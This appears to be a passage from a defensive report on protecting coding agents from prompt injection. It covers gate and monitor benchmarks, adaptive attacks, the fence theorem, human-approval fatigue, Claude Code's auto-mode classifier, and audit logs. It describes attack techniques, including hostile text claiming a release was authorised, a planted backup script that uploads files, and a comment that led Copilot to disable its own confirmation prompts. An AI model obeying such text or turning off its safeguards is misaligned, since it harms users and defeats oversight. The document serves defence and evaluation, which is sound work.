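| Defence | 1.5B: model attempted the attack | 1.5B: attack succeeded | 7B: model attempted the attack | 7B: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and marked text | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
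| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-bound monitor, marked text and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitors barely changed how often the model tried to carry out the attack, but they stopped most of the attempts. An allow-list alone did little, because many attacks misuse a tool that the task needs. Every attack that got past the task-bound monitor came from the same task, in which the agent was supposed to write a report on pressure readings and the hostile text made it write a false one. The agent used the correct tool and the correct file, so no rule about either could have stopped these attacks.

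The detector did better than any monitor on the larger model, but the researchers fixed the attacks in advance and didn't try to design one that would fool it. On the smaller model, agents with the detector completed 37% of harmless tasks, compared with 50% with no defence. With the task-bound monitor they completed 71%, apparently because it blocked unauthorised calls that the small model made by mistake. Both models are far weaker than the models people use as coding agents, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

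The paper's most striking numbers come from a simulation in which a formula decides whether the model obeys. All three in-prompt defences failed every time, both against an attacker with up to 25 attempts and when the model was fully compromised and obeyed every instruction. With the task-bound monitor, the compromised model still achieved some unauthorised effect in 23.1% of runs, but never a severe one, such as changing a configuration or running a shell command.

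Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that in-prompt defences weaken with each attempt, and a model that obeys everything ignores a warning by definition. Their real runs don't support the assumed weakening for the detector. They also had to reject the formula when they measured the smaller model's obedience directly, because the model followed one wording half the time and a supposedly stronger one only 4% of the time. For the other result, the task-bound monitor's permissions were identical to the judging program's list of allowed effects. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor's near-perfect score partly results from this match.

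The more useful results show how much the checks depend on well-written rules. Of 33 working variations on the attacks, the allow-list would have admitted 27, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. This test used the monitors' real code and needed no assumption about the model. In the simulation, a compromised model caused average harm of 0.69 on a ten-point scale when the policy was complete, 1.62 when about a fifth of the rules were missing, and 3.21 when two fifths were missing. Teams will often have incomplete policies because they must work out the correct list of permitted calls themselves.

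### Attackers who adapt to the gate

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most tests of action gates use only a fixed set of attacks, repeating a mistake made with in-prompt defences. Developers of those defences had often reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues then designed attacks for each of twelve in-prompt defences, and most failed more than 90% of the time. Gates outside the model had received much less testing of this kind, although Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

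In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent themselves. Its fixed check offers little to argue with, so they aimed at the model that writes the rules. Their hostile text presented the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised, in the hope that this model would add a rule permitting it. This is the same sort of claim as the one in the meeting-notes skill, directed at the gate's rule-writer as well as the agent. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for both roles and ran the study three times on AgentDojo:

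| Application | Attacks, no defence | Fixed attack, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Both columns on completed tasks come from runs with the fixed attack. The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one on average, which is encouraging. But the polite wording meant to persuade the rule-writer probably also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to the gate. The workspace tasks can't be used to judge Progent's security, because no attack succeeded there even without it.

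With Progent, each task took about 15 times as many model calls, and the agent completed 40% fewer tasks. A more capable model might write better rules and make this drop smaller. The drop can't fairly be compared with CaMeL's seven percentage points, because the two tests used very different models.

The study isn't peer-reviewed, and Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of gate. They acknowledge that they didn't test attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the defence, or attacks that used only calls the rules already allowed. The second omission is more serious for a gate, because Pan and colleagues and Aljumaily and colleagues both found that the remaining harm came largely through permitted actions.

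### Withdrawing tools before untrusted text arrives

A harness can take tools away instead of judging each call. One such rule, called a fence, withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol's earlier proof about a fence covered only leaks of secrets, so it didn't apply to a release made without a release check. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, November 2026) extends the result to the agent's actions.

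The new property again compares the real agent with the reference agent, which never obeys untrusted text. For each run of the real agent, Dongol records *TE*, the trusted inputs and effects in the order they occurred. If an attacker's text can change what the agent does, the reference agent must be able to produce the same *TE* from the same trusted inputs, possibly after reading a different document.

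Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Hostile text that changes the payee to Mallory doesn't violate the property, because the reference agent would have made the same payment if the invoice had named Mallory. Text that adds a second payment violates it, since the reference agent pays only once. So does text that makes the agent delete the email. The property therefore rules out actions that the plan would never take, but allows a bad result that an ordinary false document could also have produced.

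Dongol proved that the fence also guarantees this property under the same condition. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor must have withdrawn every tool an injection could call, and nothing may restore those tools while that text remains in the context.

The fence also removes the same tools from the legitimate plan. In one of Dongol's examples, based on an AgentDojo banking task, it stops the fraudulent payment but also stops the agent from paying the genuine bill it has just read. Limiting payments to a list of the user's known billers allows the agent to pay the bill and blocks payments to strangers, but it doesn't prevent a second payment to a biller on the list.

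An agent can also change its own rules. In a flaw reported in 2025, a comment in a source file could lead GitHub Copilot to turn off confirmation prompts in a settings file and then run a command. In Dongol's model, withdrawing permission for the command alone doesn't help, because the agent can restore it by editing the settings. The harness must also withdraw the ability to edit, or keep the settings out of the agent's reach. Visual Studio Code, the editor in which Copilot runs, now asks the user before the agent edits those files.

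If a stranger's skill counts as untrusted, a strict fence would withdraw the tools before the user had asked for anything, because the skill's description loads at the start of the session. The fence only makes sense if the team releases software in a separate session that lists only the team's own skills. Even there, the agent would lose the release tool as soon as it read a comment from an outside contributor.

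Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes that a trusted program carries out the plan. Claude Code and Codex have no such program, so withdrawing tools could stop the meeting-notes text from causing a release, but it couldn't make the model run the release check.

### Two calls from the deploy skill

Suppose the team's manifest for the deploy skill lets it read the project folder, start the website's release program and contact two of the team's servers. A colleague has examined the skill and signed it at the declared level. The meeting-notes text has been in the context since the morning.

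In one version of the example, that text leads the model to send a file of server passwords to an outside address, supposedly as a backup. The harness classifies the call as contact with a host that isn't in the manifest. The gate then refuses the call or asks a person to approve it, depending on which part of Metere's paper the builder followed, so the model's request alone isn't enough to run it. Here it doesn't matter which skill the harness attributes the call to, because meeting-notes may only write to the notes folder and isn't allowed to contact that address either.

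In the other version, the model accepts the claim that all checks have been done and starts the release program without running the release check. The manifest lists both the program and the website. Releasing software is irreversible, but at the declared level the gate allows listed effects without confirmation. It therefore allows and logs the call, and an untested version goes live.

The gate has also removed a safeguard here. The deploy skill requires the user's consent before every release, and the harness would prompt the user for consent if the skill were unverified. Because a colleague vouched for the skill, the harness doesn't do this, and consent again depends on whether the model follows the written instruction. A SkillGuard manifest avoids this by marking the release permission "confirm", which makes the harness prompt the user no matter how thoroughly anyone has examined the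 skill.

The team can protect the release check by making it a condition of the call. Before the harness starts the release program for a version *v*, it computes the hash of the files and looks it up in the test system's own record:

allow release(*v*) only if record(hash(*v*)) = pass

This rule does not depend on the model's assessment of the tests. Dongol's study of a game called Tensor Trust shows why that matters. Players wrote prompts telling a model to grant access only to someone who knew a secret code, and a single short input that contained no code got past 43 of them. Dongol picked those 43 because they failed, so they can't show how often such prompts fail. In a replay, ordinary software that compared the input with the secret code stopped the attack in all 43 cases.

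Claude Code's hooks could enforce such a condition, provided the agent can't write to the hook or the test record. The team also has to close other routes to the website. A rule about the release program won't stop the agent from copying files to the server with an ordinary shell command, so only the release program should have the server's password.

With this rule in place, the meeting-notes text can no longer cause the release of a version that hasn't passed the tests. The text could still lead the model to write a harmful change that the tests don't cover. That version would pass, its hash would match, and the program and the target would both be permitted. Metere lists wrong content on a permitted target among the failures that his check of the log can't detect, and suggests a separate check on the content. For a change to a program, that check usually requires a person to read the change.

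## Human approval and the record of what was done

The harness can hold a change until a person approves or rejects it, whether or not the model treats earlier checks as complete. Text from a loaded skill can still defeat this control if the model decides whether to ask for approval, if an earlier approval already covers the new action, or if the person approves without reading the change.

### Questions from the harness and questions from the model

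A permission prompt in Claude Code comes from the harness, which stops a tool call and waits for the user's answer. Questions can also reach the user through a tool called AskUserQuestion, but only if the model calls it. The deploy skill relies on that call to get the user's consent, so the user sees no question if the meeting-notes text leads the model to treat consent as already given.

The team can remove that dependence with an ask rule, which makes the harness ask for approval before running any matching command. According to Anthropic, ask rules apply even in the mode that skips other prompts. Claude Code also checks them before allow rules, so an ask rule should still apply even if a skill's header pre-approves the release command. In an unattended run, where nobody can answer, Claude Code refuses to run the command.

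However, an ask rule matches the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that it may not match if the same program is started with a differently written command. The rule therefore works best when the release program is the only route to the website.

Questions from the model have other weaknesses. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, Claude Code encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although it should still ask when a skill explicitly relies on questions. Claude Code also used to continue by default when an AskUserQuestion dialog went unanswered, until Anthropic changed this in a later release.

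Auto mode's classifier can block actions that break a limit the user stated in the conversation. For example, if the user writes that the agent must wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit. The model's conclusion that the review has happened doesn't lift it, so the claim in meeting-notes shouldn't either. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

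### A saved approval that covered an upload

In October 2025, Schmotz and colleagues showed how a real prompt from the harness can fail. They took a published skill for editing PowerPoint presentations and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide.

Claude Code asked for permission once to use the skill and twice to run Python commands. The researchers chose "don't ask again" when the option came up. The upload script was also a Python command, so Claude Code ran it without asking again. Its closing summary described the upload as a backup.

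The user meant to approve ordinary slide editing, but the saved answer covered a type of command. The harness followed that answer, so it would allow any command of that type, including one from the hostile line.

This was a demonstration, so it gives no success rate, and it needed a user who chose the lasting approval without having read the script. The script failed on Claude's web interface because the sandbox allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. A revised attack could leak a password there, but only if the user opened a link in the model's answer.

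Claude Code has since changed. Anthropic now says that the tool offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, and that the saved rule covers only what the option named. The user can at least see how broad the permission is, but a saved rule for shell commands applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. An approval for file edits ends with the session.

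The documentation doesn't rule out an option that covers all Python commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing a whole interpreter, such as Python. Such a rule lets the agent run almost any code.

Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so the upload script would go to the classifier. The script might still pass, because the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files the agent reads and may receive little more than the script's name. In Manual mode the broad rules apply again. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 experiment on a current version and published the result.

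### What people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later company post from August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would also have approved them, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. The same users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

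In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of these commands (89%), while only 143 testers (13.6%) refused them.

Approval fatigue accounts for part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on they approved about five in six, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't make people reliable reviewers.

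The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support a change to its own product. These are both reasons to treat 13.6% as a rough figure. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference on obvious dangers.

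*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone who approves the command to start a setup script approves everything inside the script, probably without having read it.

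Claude Code's approval prompt for a shell command also includes a short description of the command's purpose, which the model writes. Text in the model's context can therefore influence part of what the person reads when deciding whether to approve the command, even though the harness produces the prompt.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 real code reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project that waits for someone to accept it. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviews took about three and a half times as long to arrive, which the study attributes to longer queues.

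Reviewers might have approved more because the agents' code had improved. As evidence against this, the study notes that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than simply over time, and that the typical pull request didn't get smaller. But size is a poor measure of quality, and the study doesn't show that reviewers accepted more harmful changes. Reviewers may have commented less because of habituation, or because they had learned which changes needed little attention.

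Even attentive people disagree about what deserves a refusal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A team has to agree on the grounds for refusal before it can rely on every colleague to refuse the same release.

### What developers use instead of constant prompts

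*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares where current agents ask for approval. Devin, a coding agent, asks about its plan and again about the finished pull request. Codex and Gemini CLI can ask for permission to act outside their sandboxes. Claude Code shows proposed file edits as diffs, and GitHub's Copilot CLI lets users list tools to allow or deny.

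Users reject plans much more often than single commands, perhaps because a plan lets them decide on the whole task. But in Claude Code, approving a plan mainly switches the session to another permission mode. Anthropic describes no step in which the harness compares later actions with the approved plan. Approving a plan that includes the release check doesn't guarantee that the model will run it.

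Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. It began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became the default for new sessions on several plans that August. The classifier's fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for approval by repeating the meeting-notes claim to the classifier.

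In tests on the March version, Anthropic found that the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the real misses, the classifier recognised the danger but took something else in the session as consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier. A model acting as the reviewer can thus mistake something that looks like permission for permission, which is the same error the team fears from its agent.

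The classifier has since improved. After Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a safety company that built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, found that no prompt injection succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

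Auto mode also seems safer in real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so differences in the work could explain part of the gap.

Auto mode also returns some decisions to people. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier blocks production releases by default, and ask rules still trigger an approval prompt. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

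### Which prompts to keep

Some designs send reviewers fewer prompts because their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. A reviewer can read each of the five requests, but is likely to approve a dangerous one hidden among hundreds of routine ones. Metere lets verified skills skip most prompts for the same reason.

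The objection is that removing an approval prompt means relying on an earlier decision, and if that decision was wrong, nobody gets another chance to refuse the action. For a declared skill, a signer made the decision after reading its files. With "don't ask again", the user made it while thinking about another task, and in auto mode a model makes it.

Suppose, using the testers' figures, that a team cuts its approval prompts enough to raise a reviewer's chance of refusing a dangerous command from 5% to 17%. The reviewer can't refuse a command that no longer triggers a prompt. The cut therefore improves the overall chance of stopping the dangerous command only if that command is still more than roughly 29% likely to trigger a prompt, since 0.29 × 17% is about 5%.

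*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also found, in a simulation, that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. Its ranking of policies changed with how quickly it assumed people tire. A simulated attacker who flooded a person with requests always succeeded when there was no limit on their number, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when there was. On harmless tasks the designs averaged 0.75 prompts per task, so a low number of prompts is at least feasible.

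The team in the running example should clearly keep the approval prompt for releases, because a release is rare, irreversible and easy to recognise. The harness should write the prompt from the version's hash and the test system's record, so that the person approving the release doesn't depend on the model's account of the tests. That person can then concentrate on what can't be checked from a record, such as whether the team wants the change.

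### From a request to a log entry

Metere's design treats approval as part of a record. Every irreversible action goes through four steps:

1. The agent requests an operation and gives its arguments and reasons, and the harness logs the request.
2. The harness passes the request to a "broker", which the operator chose in advance, and logs the broker's identity and decision. The broker can be a person or a fixed policy. If it is a person who doesn't answer in time, the default is refusal.
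3. If the broker approves, the harness carries out the action and logs either success or an error.
4. A shared request number links these entries, so that an auditor can follow the action from start to finish.

The agent's reasons may repeat the claim from meeting-notes, so a harness that shows those reasons to the person gives the hostile text another way to influence the decision.

This log can also contain approvals that no person gave. When a declared skill requests something in its manifest, the broker approves it automatically, and the log still contains a request, a decision and a result. To find out what people saw, an auditor has to check the broker's identity.

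Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This doesn't protect against someone who can replace the whole log and compute new hashes. Metere assumes that the attacker has no such access, which means the agent must not have it either.

### Comparing the log with what changed

A complete log is useful only if it matches what happened. Metere's criterion compares two multisets, which are collections that count repeated items. *D* holds the changes observed in a chosen group of objects, such as a folder, between the start and end of a session. *S* holds the actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The function π keeps only the operation and its target and discards everything else. The session passes if

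π(*D*) = π(*S*)

Every change must have a matching record, and every record must have a matching change. Suppose the agent works in a folder with a price list, a customer list and the website's payment page:

| Case | Observed changes | Recorded as approved and executed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded deletion | Overwrite price list, delete customer list | Overwrite price list | Fails |
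| Harmful content | Overwrite payment page | Overwrite payment page | Passes |

In the first case, the user approved a new price list, but a script also deleted the customer list without going through the gate. The deletion is in *D* but not in *S*, so comparing the two reveals it. The comparison would also reveal a logged deletion that never happened, an action that failed silently, or an action that affected the wrong file.

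In the second case, the user approved an update to the payment page, and the agent replaced the company's bank details with an attacker's. The operation and target are the same in the approval and the record, and the criterion doesn't compare the content, so it can't detect the fraud.

Metere lists other things the comparison misses. An agent can read a secret and send it out through a channel that neither the log nor the observed objects cover. Someone outside the session can also change a file while the agent is working, and the comparison can't tell that change from the agent's if both affect the same target.

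A team would also need to adjust the definition before using it on ordinary work. *D* includes every change to the observed files, but *S* includes only irreversible actions. If the agent saves notes through the harness's buffer, which counts as reversible, the change appears in *D* but has no match in *S*. The team would have to add reversible changes to *S* or leave them out of *D*.

A skipped release check also goes undetected. The release took place, the broker approved it and the log recorded it, so both sides match. To find the omission, an auditor would also have to look up the released version in the test system's record.

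### The two tests of the criterion

Metere first tested the criterion in a simulation that varied the number of files (10, 50 or 200), agents (2, 4 or 8) and rounds (5, 10 or 25). Each of the 27 combinations ran 200 times under each of five conditions, for 27,000 runs. One condition had no fault, and each of the other four had one inserted fault: a change outside the gate, a false log entry, a silent failure or an action on the wrong target. The criterion raised no false alarms in the 5,400 runs without a fault and detected the fault in all 21,600 others.

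This result was close to guaranteed, because the four inserted faults are the ones the criterion is defined to detect, and each makes the two multisets unequal. The runs test whether the program implements the definition correctly, but they do not measure how often real failures take one of these forms. They also provide no evidence about human approval, because the broker approved every request automatically.

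The second test used messages written by models from ten families. Of 9,724 payloads sent through Discord and Telegram, 4,816 were meant as attacks and 4,908 were legitimate. Recall is the share of intended attacks that a system caught:

| System | Recall | Legitimate payloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0% | not reported |
| Criterion, log and a scanner for sensitive data | 76.3% | 0.0% |
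| The same with a behavioural monitor | 80.2% | 0.6% |

Metere attributes the shortfall in recall to the quality of the attacks. The models sometimes refused to write an attack, produced malformed output, or wrote something that amounted to a harmless action. These samples still counted as attacks, although they gave the system nothing to detect. Among payloads that contained one of the four faults, recall was 100% for every model family.

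The explanation is plausible, since models often refuse such requests. But it makes the 100% figure nearly as predictable as the simulation's result, because the figure again covers only the faults that the criterion can detect. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the last row, where the behavioural monitor caught about 190 payloads that the simpler system missed. If everything the simpler system missed was harmless, those catches were false alarms. If some of them were real attacks, the criterion can't detect those attacks.

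### When the alarm comes

A log reveals an effect only after it has happened. Ending the session when the comparison fails, as Metere's harness does for tested skills, limits further damage but doesn't undo the first action. An alarm a minute after the customer list is deleted is still useful if the team has a backup. But if server passwords have been sent to an outside address, the team can only replace them.
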